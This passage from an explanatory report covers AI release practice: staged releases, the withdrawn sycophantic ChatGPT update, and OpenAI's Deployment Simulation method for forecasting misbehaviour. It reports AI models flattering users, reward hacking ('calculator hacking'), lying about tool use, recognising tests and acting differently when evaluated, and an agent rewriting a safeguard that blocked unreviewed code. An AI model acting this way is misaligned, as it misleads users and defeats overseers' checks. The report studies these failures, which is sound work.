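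The harmless outcome does not prove these critics right. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model in February, so nobody can tell whether the staging prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent. The second explanation is more plausible for the later months, when similar models were available elsewhere.

OpenAI later came close to the critics' view. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which the company published by March 2025, cited GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. It attributed this caution to OpenAI's former belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disagreed. He said that no part of the decision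 had rested on this belief, that the company had released the model incrementally and shared its lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it.

The 2019 announcements mostly support Brundage. In them, OpenAI gave spam, impersonation and propaganda as its reasons for caution, and its argument did not involve a sudden leap to AGI. However, OpenAI did not adopt the incremental plan until three months after the first decision. Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He feared that the new account would make people treat concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence the company would "just keep shipping".

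*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, supported outside audits during a staged release but saw a problem with letting the developer choose who gets early access. Auditors may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. The report therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make the choice. The board could also bring in people with a wider range of uses in mind.

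### What a stage can limit

The stages of GPT-2's release limited model size. A developer can also limit who has access, which features they can use, or how much the system may do without a person's approval. The invented office could give its drafting tool to two reviewers before the others, leave out the feature that opens clients' files, or let the tool only suggest changes for a few months before allowing it to send drafts by itself.

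How a developer limits a release affects what it can learn. Testing a small model reveals little about the mistakes a large one will make. A few experts with the full model will find more of those mistakes, but their experience is weak evidence of how beginners will behave. If people approve every action a system takes, they cannot find out what it would do unsupervised.

How far a developer can reverse a release depends mainly on where the model's weights are stored. Once a company publishes the weights, users download them, and the company cannot delete those copies or stop users from removing content filters or passing the file on. With hosted access, the weights stay on the company's servers, which handle every request. The company can record requests, limit their number, block an account or replace the model. OpenAI later replaced a model this way when an update made ChatGPT flatter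 its users.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places ways of releasing a model on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API (an interface that lets other programs use the model), downloadable and fully open. Users of a hosted chatbot can do little more than type prompts and read the answers. An API can offer more, such as fine-tuning, while still letting the company track what users do.

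A plan to move slowly along this scale can fail at once if the weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Restricting downloads to approved people is also unreliable because they can share the file, though Solaiman still considers it a useful barrier.

Hosting a model also has disadvantages. Outside researchers can examine a model much more thoroughly if they can download it, and a company that keeps the weights decides who may use the model and for what. Solaiman found that developers, especially large companies with powerful models, had moved towards closed or limited access since GPT-2. This made their releases easier to reverse but gave outsiders less opportunity to check them.

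### Iterative deployment

OpenAI now calls its general approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, studying how people use it and applying the lessons to the next one. The company now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It also argues that gradual exposure gives society time to adapt, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

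In the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI held back a full system it already had. Under iterative deployment, a company can release every system in full, with each new system serving as the next step. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that this approach works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little.

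OpenAI allows for exceptions. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the company may restrict it to trusted users or constrained settings, or release only tools that the AI has developed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that tests had missed, so the company paused access until it had improved its safeguards.

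### A model for selected users: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 OpenAI's competitor Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, mostly without human guidance. This ability could help defenders repair software or criminals break into it.

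The model had already passed through one stage inside the company. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company feared that an early version would damage internal systems, so it held a 24-hour review before staff could use that version widely. It had never held such a review before. Staff received the model on 24 February, and tests of its hacking skills then led to the decision against general release. Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require that decision, so the company could reverse it without breaking the policy.

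Anthropic gave model access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that before it could release models this capable to the public, it needed safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to introduce and improve these safeguards with a less risky model, and to report within 90 days on what it and its partners had learned.

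The plan drew on two sources of evidence, and each covered only part of the problem. The partners could show how useful the model was for defence, but not how criminals would use it, because Anthropic had chosen them for their trustworthiness. Releasing a less capable model to ordinary users would expose the safeguards to real attempts at misuse. But safeguards that hold on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one, and a single answer that gets past them can do more damage.

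On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It also expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so waiting could gain only limited time, as with GPT-2.

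One week later the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Perhaps the safeguards had been nearly ready. But Anthropic had not specified in either of its announcements about the project how many attacks the safeguards must block or who would check, so outsiders could not use the announcements to judge whether the company had met its own condition.

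The release also showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly, and that the decision may come from outside the company. Within days, Anthropic took Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, offline to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Many cybersecurity experts criticised the government's action (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). The government later lifted the restriction. By November 2026 Anthropic was offering one underlying model as Fable 5.2 for the public, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and as Mythos 5.2 for organisations it had vetted (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

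OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected users first, in June 2026, because the US government had asked it to. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it wanted to learn whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. Trusted partners are well placed to judge the effect on normal work because they notice when the system wrongly refuses a request. To test whether the safeguards constrained misuse, OpenAI relied largely on deliberate attacks by its own models and by outside testers. The company objected to government approval of users as a long-term arrangement because such approval keeps the best tools from many people, including those who defend computer systems.

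### Whether people can learn safety from use

OpenAI defends iterative deployment by arguing that developers and society have to learn from experience what tests and theory cannot predict. Critics dispute whether they will learn it in time and whether the lessons will apply to the systems that matter most.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories argued that companies were racing to develop and deploy systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. They called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They thought developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. OpenAI expects to gain much of that confidence through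 deployment, whereas the signatories wanted developers to have it before building the systems. Hamza Chaudhry, who works for the institute, told Nolan in 2025 that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public", because gradual rollouts can expose people to harmful capabilities before anyone has dealt with them.

If surprises are as hard to avoid as van de Poel thinks, nobody can fully meet the letter's standard before release. But a pause would give developers time to learn by the other means that his first condition requires.

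Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more radical objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding the cause and trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this will not work for an AI much more capable than people, because its first serious failure could kill everyone. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but a weak system cannot overpower its makers whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a system capable of overpowering them would behave. They conclude that governments should stop the development of such AI.

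A good record would do little to answer this objection. Suppose a developer releases 20 systems without a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that the chance of catastrophe per release is below about 15%, and only if the next system resembles the previous ones in the relevant ways. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would resemble them. OpenAI partly agrees, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Its doctrine still depends on those lessons carrying over well enough, and on developers noticing when they no longer do.

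Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a single failure could be so decisive. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the adoption of AI, which they expect to take decades because people, organisations and laws change slowly. AI gains power over the world only as people use it, so they expect many opportunities to notice problems and respond. They favour resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm. Against phishing, for example, they trust email filters and similar defences more than a model's refusal to write the message, because a request for an innocent-looking email usually doesn't reveal what the user intends to do with it. They also oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, since that creates single points of failure and gives fewer people the means to build defences.

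Narayanan and Kapoor thus share OpenAI's belief that people can correct mistakes as they go, but they rely on slow adoption rather than small differences between successive models, so a sudden jump in ability would worry them less. Their argument would be weaker if an AI could do great harm before many people had adopted it. Mythos Preview is a difficult case for them because one attacker with such a model could threaten software that millions of people use, however slowly everyone else adopts AI. Yet Anthropic's response was partly the kind they recommend, since it gave defenders the model so they could repair their software. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, such repairs would not protect against an AI able to find flaws faster than people can fix them.

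## The ChatGPT update withdrawn for flattering its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The update had passed the company's pre-release tests, including an A/B test in which users preferred it. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could restore an earlier version in about a day. A few months later OpenAI tried to remove the whole model, GPT-4o, but some users had become too attached to give it up.

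### From release to rollback

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update to all users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Only a small number of users had tried the new version before the rollout. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

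OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring early use and feedback, and users were already complaining. When one of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, saying that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

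By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This reduced the flattery quickly because it didn't require replacing the model. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

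### How the model learned to flatter

In the last phase of training, a language model writes answers to many prompts. Several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like it, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer sets the weight of each signal.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update also included changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

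An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose a user submits a weak business plan, and training scores a candid answer 3 points higher than a flattering one. Adding the thumbs ratings cuts that lead by 2 points, and so does a second change. Either change alone leaves the candid answer 1 point ahead, but together they put the flattering answer 1 point ahead, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

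OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights. The interaction between the changes explains how the flattery arose, but not why OpenAI missed it, since the company had tested the combined model before launch.

### What each review showed

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on prepared sets of prompts | Generally good, but no test tracked sycophancy |
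| Expert trial use | Staff talked with the model and judged how it behaved | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked the new version |

The safety tests mostly covered deliberate misuse, but sycophancy can harm a user who has no bad intentions and asks for an opinion. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned this work into a test that a new version had to pass. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

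Accounts of the expert trial differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, some of the experts had identified sycophancy as a problem before launch.

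OpenAI weighed these doubts against good test scores and a successful A/B test. Four employees told the *Times* that users in the test had preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The company launched the update because of these positive results and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling its experts because of automated tests and A/B results.

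The decision is understandable, since a company that halted every release over a few colleagues' misgivings would release very little. But the A/B test was weaker confirmation than it seemed. OpenAI had relied partly on users' thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so if users reward flattery, the same bias affects both. The experts' opinions were subjective, but they did not depend on whether users approved.

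### What users' approval leaves out

The A/B test was probably accurate in showing that users liked the new version more, but it did not show whether that version was good for them or for the people around them. Researchers have since studied that question in experiments.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. They randomly assigned each person an AI that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, people with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants in these experiments wrote messages to the other person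 in a conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

The person who doesn't receive an apology may never have used the chatbot, so an A/B test of its users would not record that person's loss. A product team looking only at ratings and return visits would choose the sycophantic version.

These experiments had no neutral AI, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving AI making people more apologetic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) and found that a single sycophantic conversation did not lead people to blame the other person more.

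Their main trial lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people, most of whom talked to an AI about personal matters every other day. Those who used the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The effect is small, but a test based on each conversation's ratings would have favoured the sycophantic AI, because participants felt better after talking to it. Other trials have measured loneliness and dependence over longer periods.

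Ratings can also miss very large differences in accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one model under four sets of instructions, challenging its answers to factual questions. The model was accurate 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic. About 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy or improve their emails. They rated the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and their ratings of the ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. The tasks gave them few chances to catch factual errors, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly. Flattery may therefore do little harm in many everyday uses, but satisfaction scores would not show where it does harm.

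People may not recognise flattery when they receive it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving technical problems, participants largely failed to notice how sycophancy affected the chatbot's answers. One blamed their poor results on having asked the wrong questions. Another gave the less sycophantic chatbot a low reliability score because they still did not believe its diagnosis, which contradicted their own mistaken theory. This may help explain why the April update pleased users in the A/B test but drew complaints as soon as everyone had it. Each person in the test saw only their own conversations, but after the launch people could compare absurd examples in public. The people who complained were also self-selected and perhaps more attentive than most.

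Serious but rare harm is hard to detect in a small test. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. If an update raised that share to 0.10%, or 240,000 more people, an A/B test would need about 150,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting it would also require counting the cases, and in April 2025 OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress.

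In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) present the strongest evidence against the general worry about sycophancy. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted an AI. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who consulted the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no AI. Of 249 experts, 82.3% had predicted that the AI would drive people further apart. Making the AI much more sycophantic weakened this effect, but users also enjoyed it less and found it less useful.

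These results conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with no AI, while Cheng and colleagues compared two AIs. A sycophantic adviser can be better than none but worse than a franker one. Cheng and colleagues also studied quarrels, in which people have more pride at stake than in an investment task. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn how much praise to expect and discount it, so sycophancy misleads them mainly when it exceeds what they are used to. The April update fits that description. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users had no warning that ChatGPT's praise had become less informative.

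Repeated testing could make the problem worse. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* describes a hypothetical company that constantly tests small changes and keeps only those that do not drive users away. Choosing the winner of each test would gradually produce a flattering or habit-forming product, even if nobody intended it. The post cites OpenAI's purchase of Statsig, a company founded to support rapid experimentation, as a sign that such testing may grow. Users in Conlon and Schwardmann's study disliked extreme sycophancy, which suggests a limit, but a model could become considerably more flattering before reaching it.

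### What the rollback restored

The rollback returned ChatGPT to a version from late March, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. If a model has drifted over several updates, rolling back the latest one may restore a version with the same fault.

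The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. Cases continued after OpenAI rolled back the April update, and the company did not release the more cautious model until August. The update was live for only a few days, so these cases do not show what effect it had, and they do not prove that ChatGPT caused the crises.

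That model was GPT-5. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, according to *Egy korszak véget ér* on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users, who protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

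In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed personal attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Many users objected to losing the choice of model as well as the model itself. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a similar reaction from a Japanese user, who compared the old model to a friend and had "cried all morning".

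Even after OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o, users who chose it could be switched to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in late September that this might happen in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, examined 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that users wanted continued access to GPT-4o, objected to changes in how it behaved, and doubted that newer models were adequate replacements.

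These attachments put pressure on OpenAI. In October 2025 Turley told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. The company let customers choose between personalities, including a "friendly" one. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal, which is a form of lock-in.

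OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. At ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes some users calling for petitions and others trying to build their own versions before the deadline. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

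OpenAI could undo the April update in a day because it still had the previous version and people had used the new one for less than a week. By August, GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and users had formed habits and attachments that the company could not roll back. Low use of GPT-4o in February did not prove that those attachments had faded, because some users may have transferred them to successors that OpenAI had made warmer in response to the protest.

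Longer notice and a period with both models available would probably make such a change easier for users, particularly if they are upset partly about losing the choice. But if the old model is the more sycophantic one, every extra month prolongs their exposure to it. A developer can avoid much of this dilemma only by catching the sycophancy before people come to depend on the model.

### The promised changes

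After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a formal reason to block its launch, add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and explain even small updates. It also promised to let volunteers try some new versions in an "alpha" phase. By late 2026, the published evidence that it had made these changes was uneven.

OpenAI has begun to measure sycophancy. It reported that sycophancy in real use was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users with GPT-5 than with the previous model. Some users told TechRadar in 2026 that the flattery was as bad as ever, although five tests by its reporter suggested otherwise (TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*).

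OpenAI also publishes more about routine updates. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update, covers mental health, users under 18 and performance in cases that users had flagged. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has similar sections on mental health and flagged cases, and also includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated use. The card's chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment have no separate heading for sycophancy, though other tests may cover it.

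Neither report's list of tests shows whether a bad result for personality or sycophancy would stop a launch. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model in 2026, which shows that it is willing to stop in some circumstances. It would be clearer that OpenAI had kept this promise if, because experts distrusted a version's behaviour, it had held that version back even though users liked it. The opt-in alpha phase is also hard to verify, because OpenAI promised it only for some releases and could have run it without publicity. Outsiders can't learn from a test phase if the company doesn't publish the results.

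## Predicting a model's behaviour by replaying real conversations

OpenAI missed the flattery in its April 2025 update partly because none of its tests measured it. In June 2026 the company published a method, Deployment Simulation, that should make such surprises rarer. Before a release, researchers take recent conversations between users and the current model and have the new model answer instead. They use the results to estimate how often the new model will misbehave in ordinary use, and the company can check that estimate after the release.

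### Three weaknesses of ordinary tests

Most pre-release tests use prompts that people write, generate with another model or select because an earlier model answered them badly. Testers therefore measure only the failures they have thought of. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Thinking in November 2025 with a new failure that the company was not yet tracking. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted.

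Chosen prompts also over-represent difficult situations. They show how a model handles a hard request but not how often it will fail in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that GPT-5 failed on 24.1% of OpenAI's challenging prompts about harassment, while only 32 of every 100,000 answers in real use contained harassment. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers.

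Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked whether transcripts came from tests or real use, labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and almost 100% of the traditional test transcripts as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

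Without being asked, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in its chain of thought in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own), compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The problem has since grown. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra includes tests that the firm Apollo Research ran for deception and sabotage. The model expressed awareness of being tested in up to half of the samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

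### How Deployment Simulation works

Suppose a user has sent the current model five messages about a tax return. After software has removed identifying details, the researchers proceed in five steps:

1. They pick one of the user's messages at random, say the third. They keep everything up to that message, including the old model's first two answers, and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model, the one awaiting release, writes the next answer.
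3. An automated audit searches the answers to many such conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Another model grades each answer for every known kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share of bad answers becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

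Random selection keeps hard and easy requests in their usual proportions. The simulated conversations also look real because the users' messages are real. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of conversations from real use. Nobody has to invent the right prompt to expose a problem, but the audit still has to detect what is wrong with the answer. Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.1's release and found that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking in advance. This result covers only one failure, which was fairly common and which they already knew about.

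The fifth step is unusual for a safety test because a forecast of 20 bad answers per 100,000 can turn out to be wrong, whereas a benchmark score isn't a prediction about real use.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The evaluation covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to false claims about using a tool. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking in advance and tested the method on the earlier releases retrospectively.

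The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a service gives a billion answers a week and 100,000 of them are bad (10 in every 100,000), a forecast with that error would be 150,000 or about 67,000. That is probably accurate enough to decide which problem to work on first. But half of the errors were larger, and the worst were roughly ten times as large.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error factor |
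|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The table gives rates per 100,000 answers for five of the 20 behaviours. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

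They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's challenging prompts, which cover only some of the behaviours. When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

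The other method, which assumed that the new model would behave like the last one, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but that comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor on all 11. A developer also does not know beforehand which behaviours will change that much.

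Before a release, the developer sees only the forecasts. Eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from the behaviour's real rate in GPT-5.2 by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of these behaviours then moved in the predicted direction and three moved the other way. A large predicted change is therefore worth investigating but not yet reliable. Comparing simulations of both models, as Williams and colleagues do to predict direction, should work better because errors the simulations share cancel out.

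The evidence that the method beats the challenging prompts is weaker than the 12 out of 13 suggests, because its strength depends on which version of the forecasts is used. Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. If the two methods were equally good, an advantage as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 13% of the time with the first forecasts and 0.6% of the time with the second. The second figure rose to 4.7% when the team corrected a mistake that had weakened the challenging-prompts forecasts. Because they made this correction after seeing the results, they do not treat the final comparison as confirmatory. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions.

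### Coding agents

Replaying a chat is fairly simple because most of what the model needs is in the text. A coding agent's task is harder to replay, since the agent may have used tools hundreds of times, reading and changing files that no longer exist in the same form. Researchers also can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to predict.

OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools. If the agent asks to open a file, for example, the second model writes what the computer would probably have returned. To make these replies realistic, OpenAI gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The tasks, about 120,000 of them, came from OpenAI's own staff. Another model then saw a real and a simulated run side by side and had to pick the real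 one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of them. A model that could not tell the runs apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

OpenAI has since used the method on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to deploy unreviewed code urgently, and Astra rewrote the safeguard that blocked this.

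These simulations were less convincing than the earlier ones. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This would rule out test awareness as the reason for the difference only if models always wrote down their suspicions, and according to the same report, Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

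Test awareness has continued to increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and he expects later versions to always recognise tests unless the company changes course. Replaying real tasks removes the clues that careless testers leave, but a capable agent may still notice flaws in a simulated computer. The method's advantage in hiding tests from models may therefore shrink as models improve.

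### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations. Outsiders might use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat predictions were also correct 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, compared with 50% for guessing.

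On average, the predictions are surprisingly good for such old material. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contain only a greeting. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with using tools or carrying out longer tasks as for the rest. WildChat's users were mostly just chatting, so their conversations rarely give a model the opportunity to misreport a search or claim to be working in the background.

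An outside auditor also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which graders use to tell a lie from a mistake. Without it, Williams and colleagues' average error for the behaviours that depend on such judgements rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Public data allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer the same 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to identify misaligned answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, and the study ranked them in almost the same order as Petri did. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. The order barely changed when they used o3 as the judge instead, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from a different developer would have been a better check.

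### Failures too rare to find

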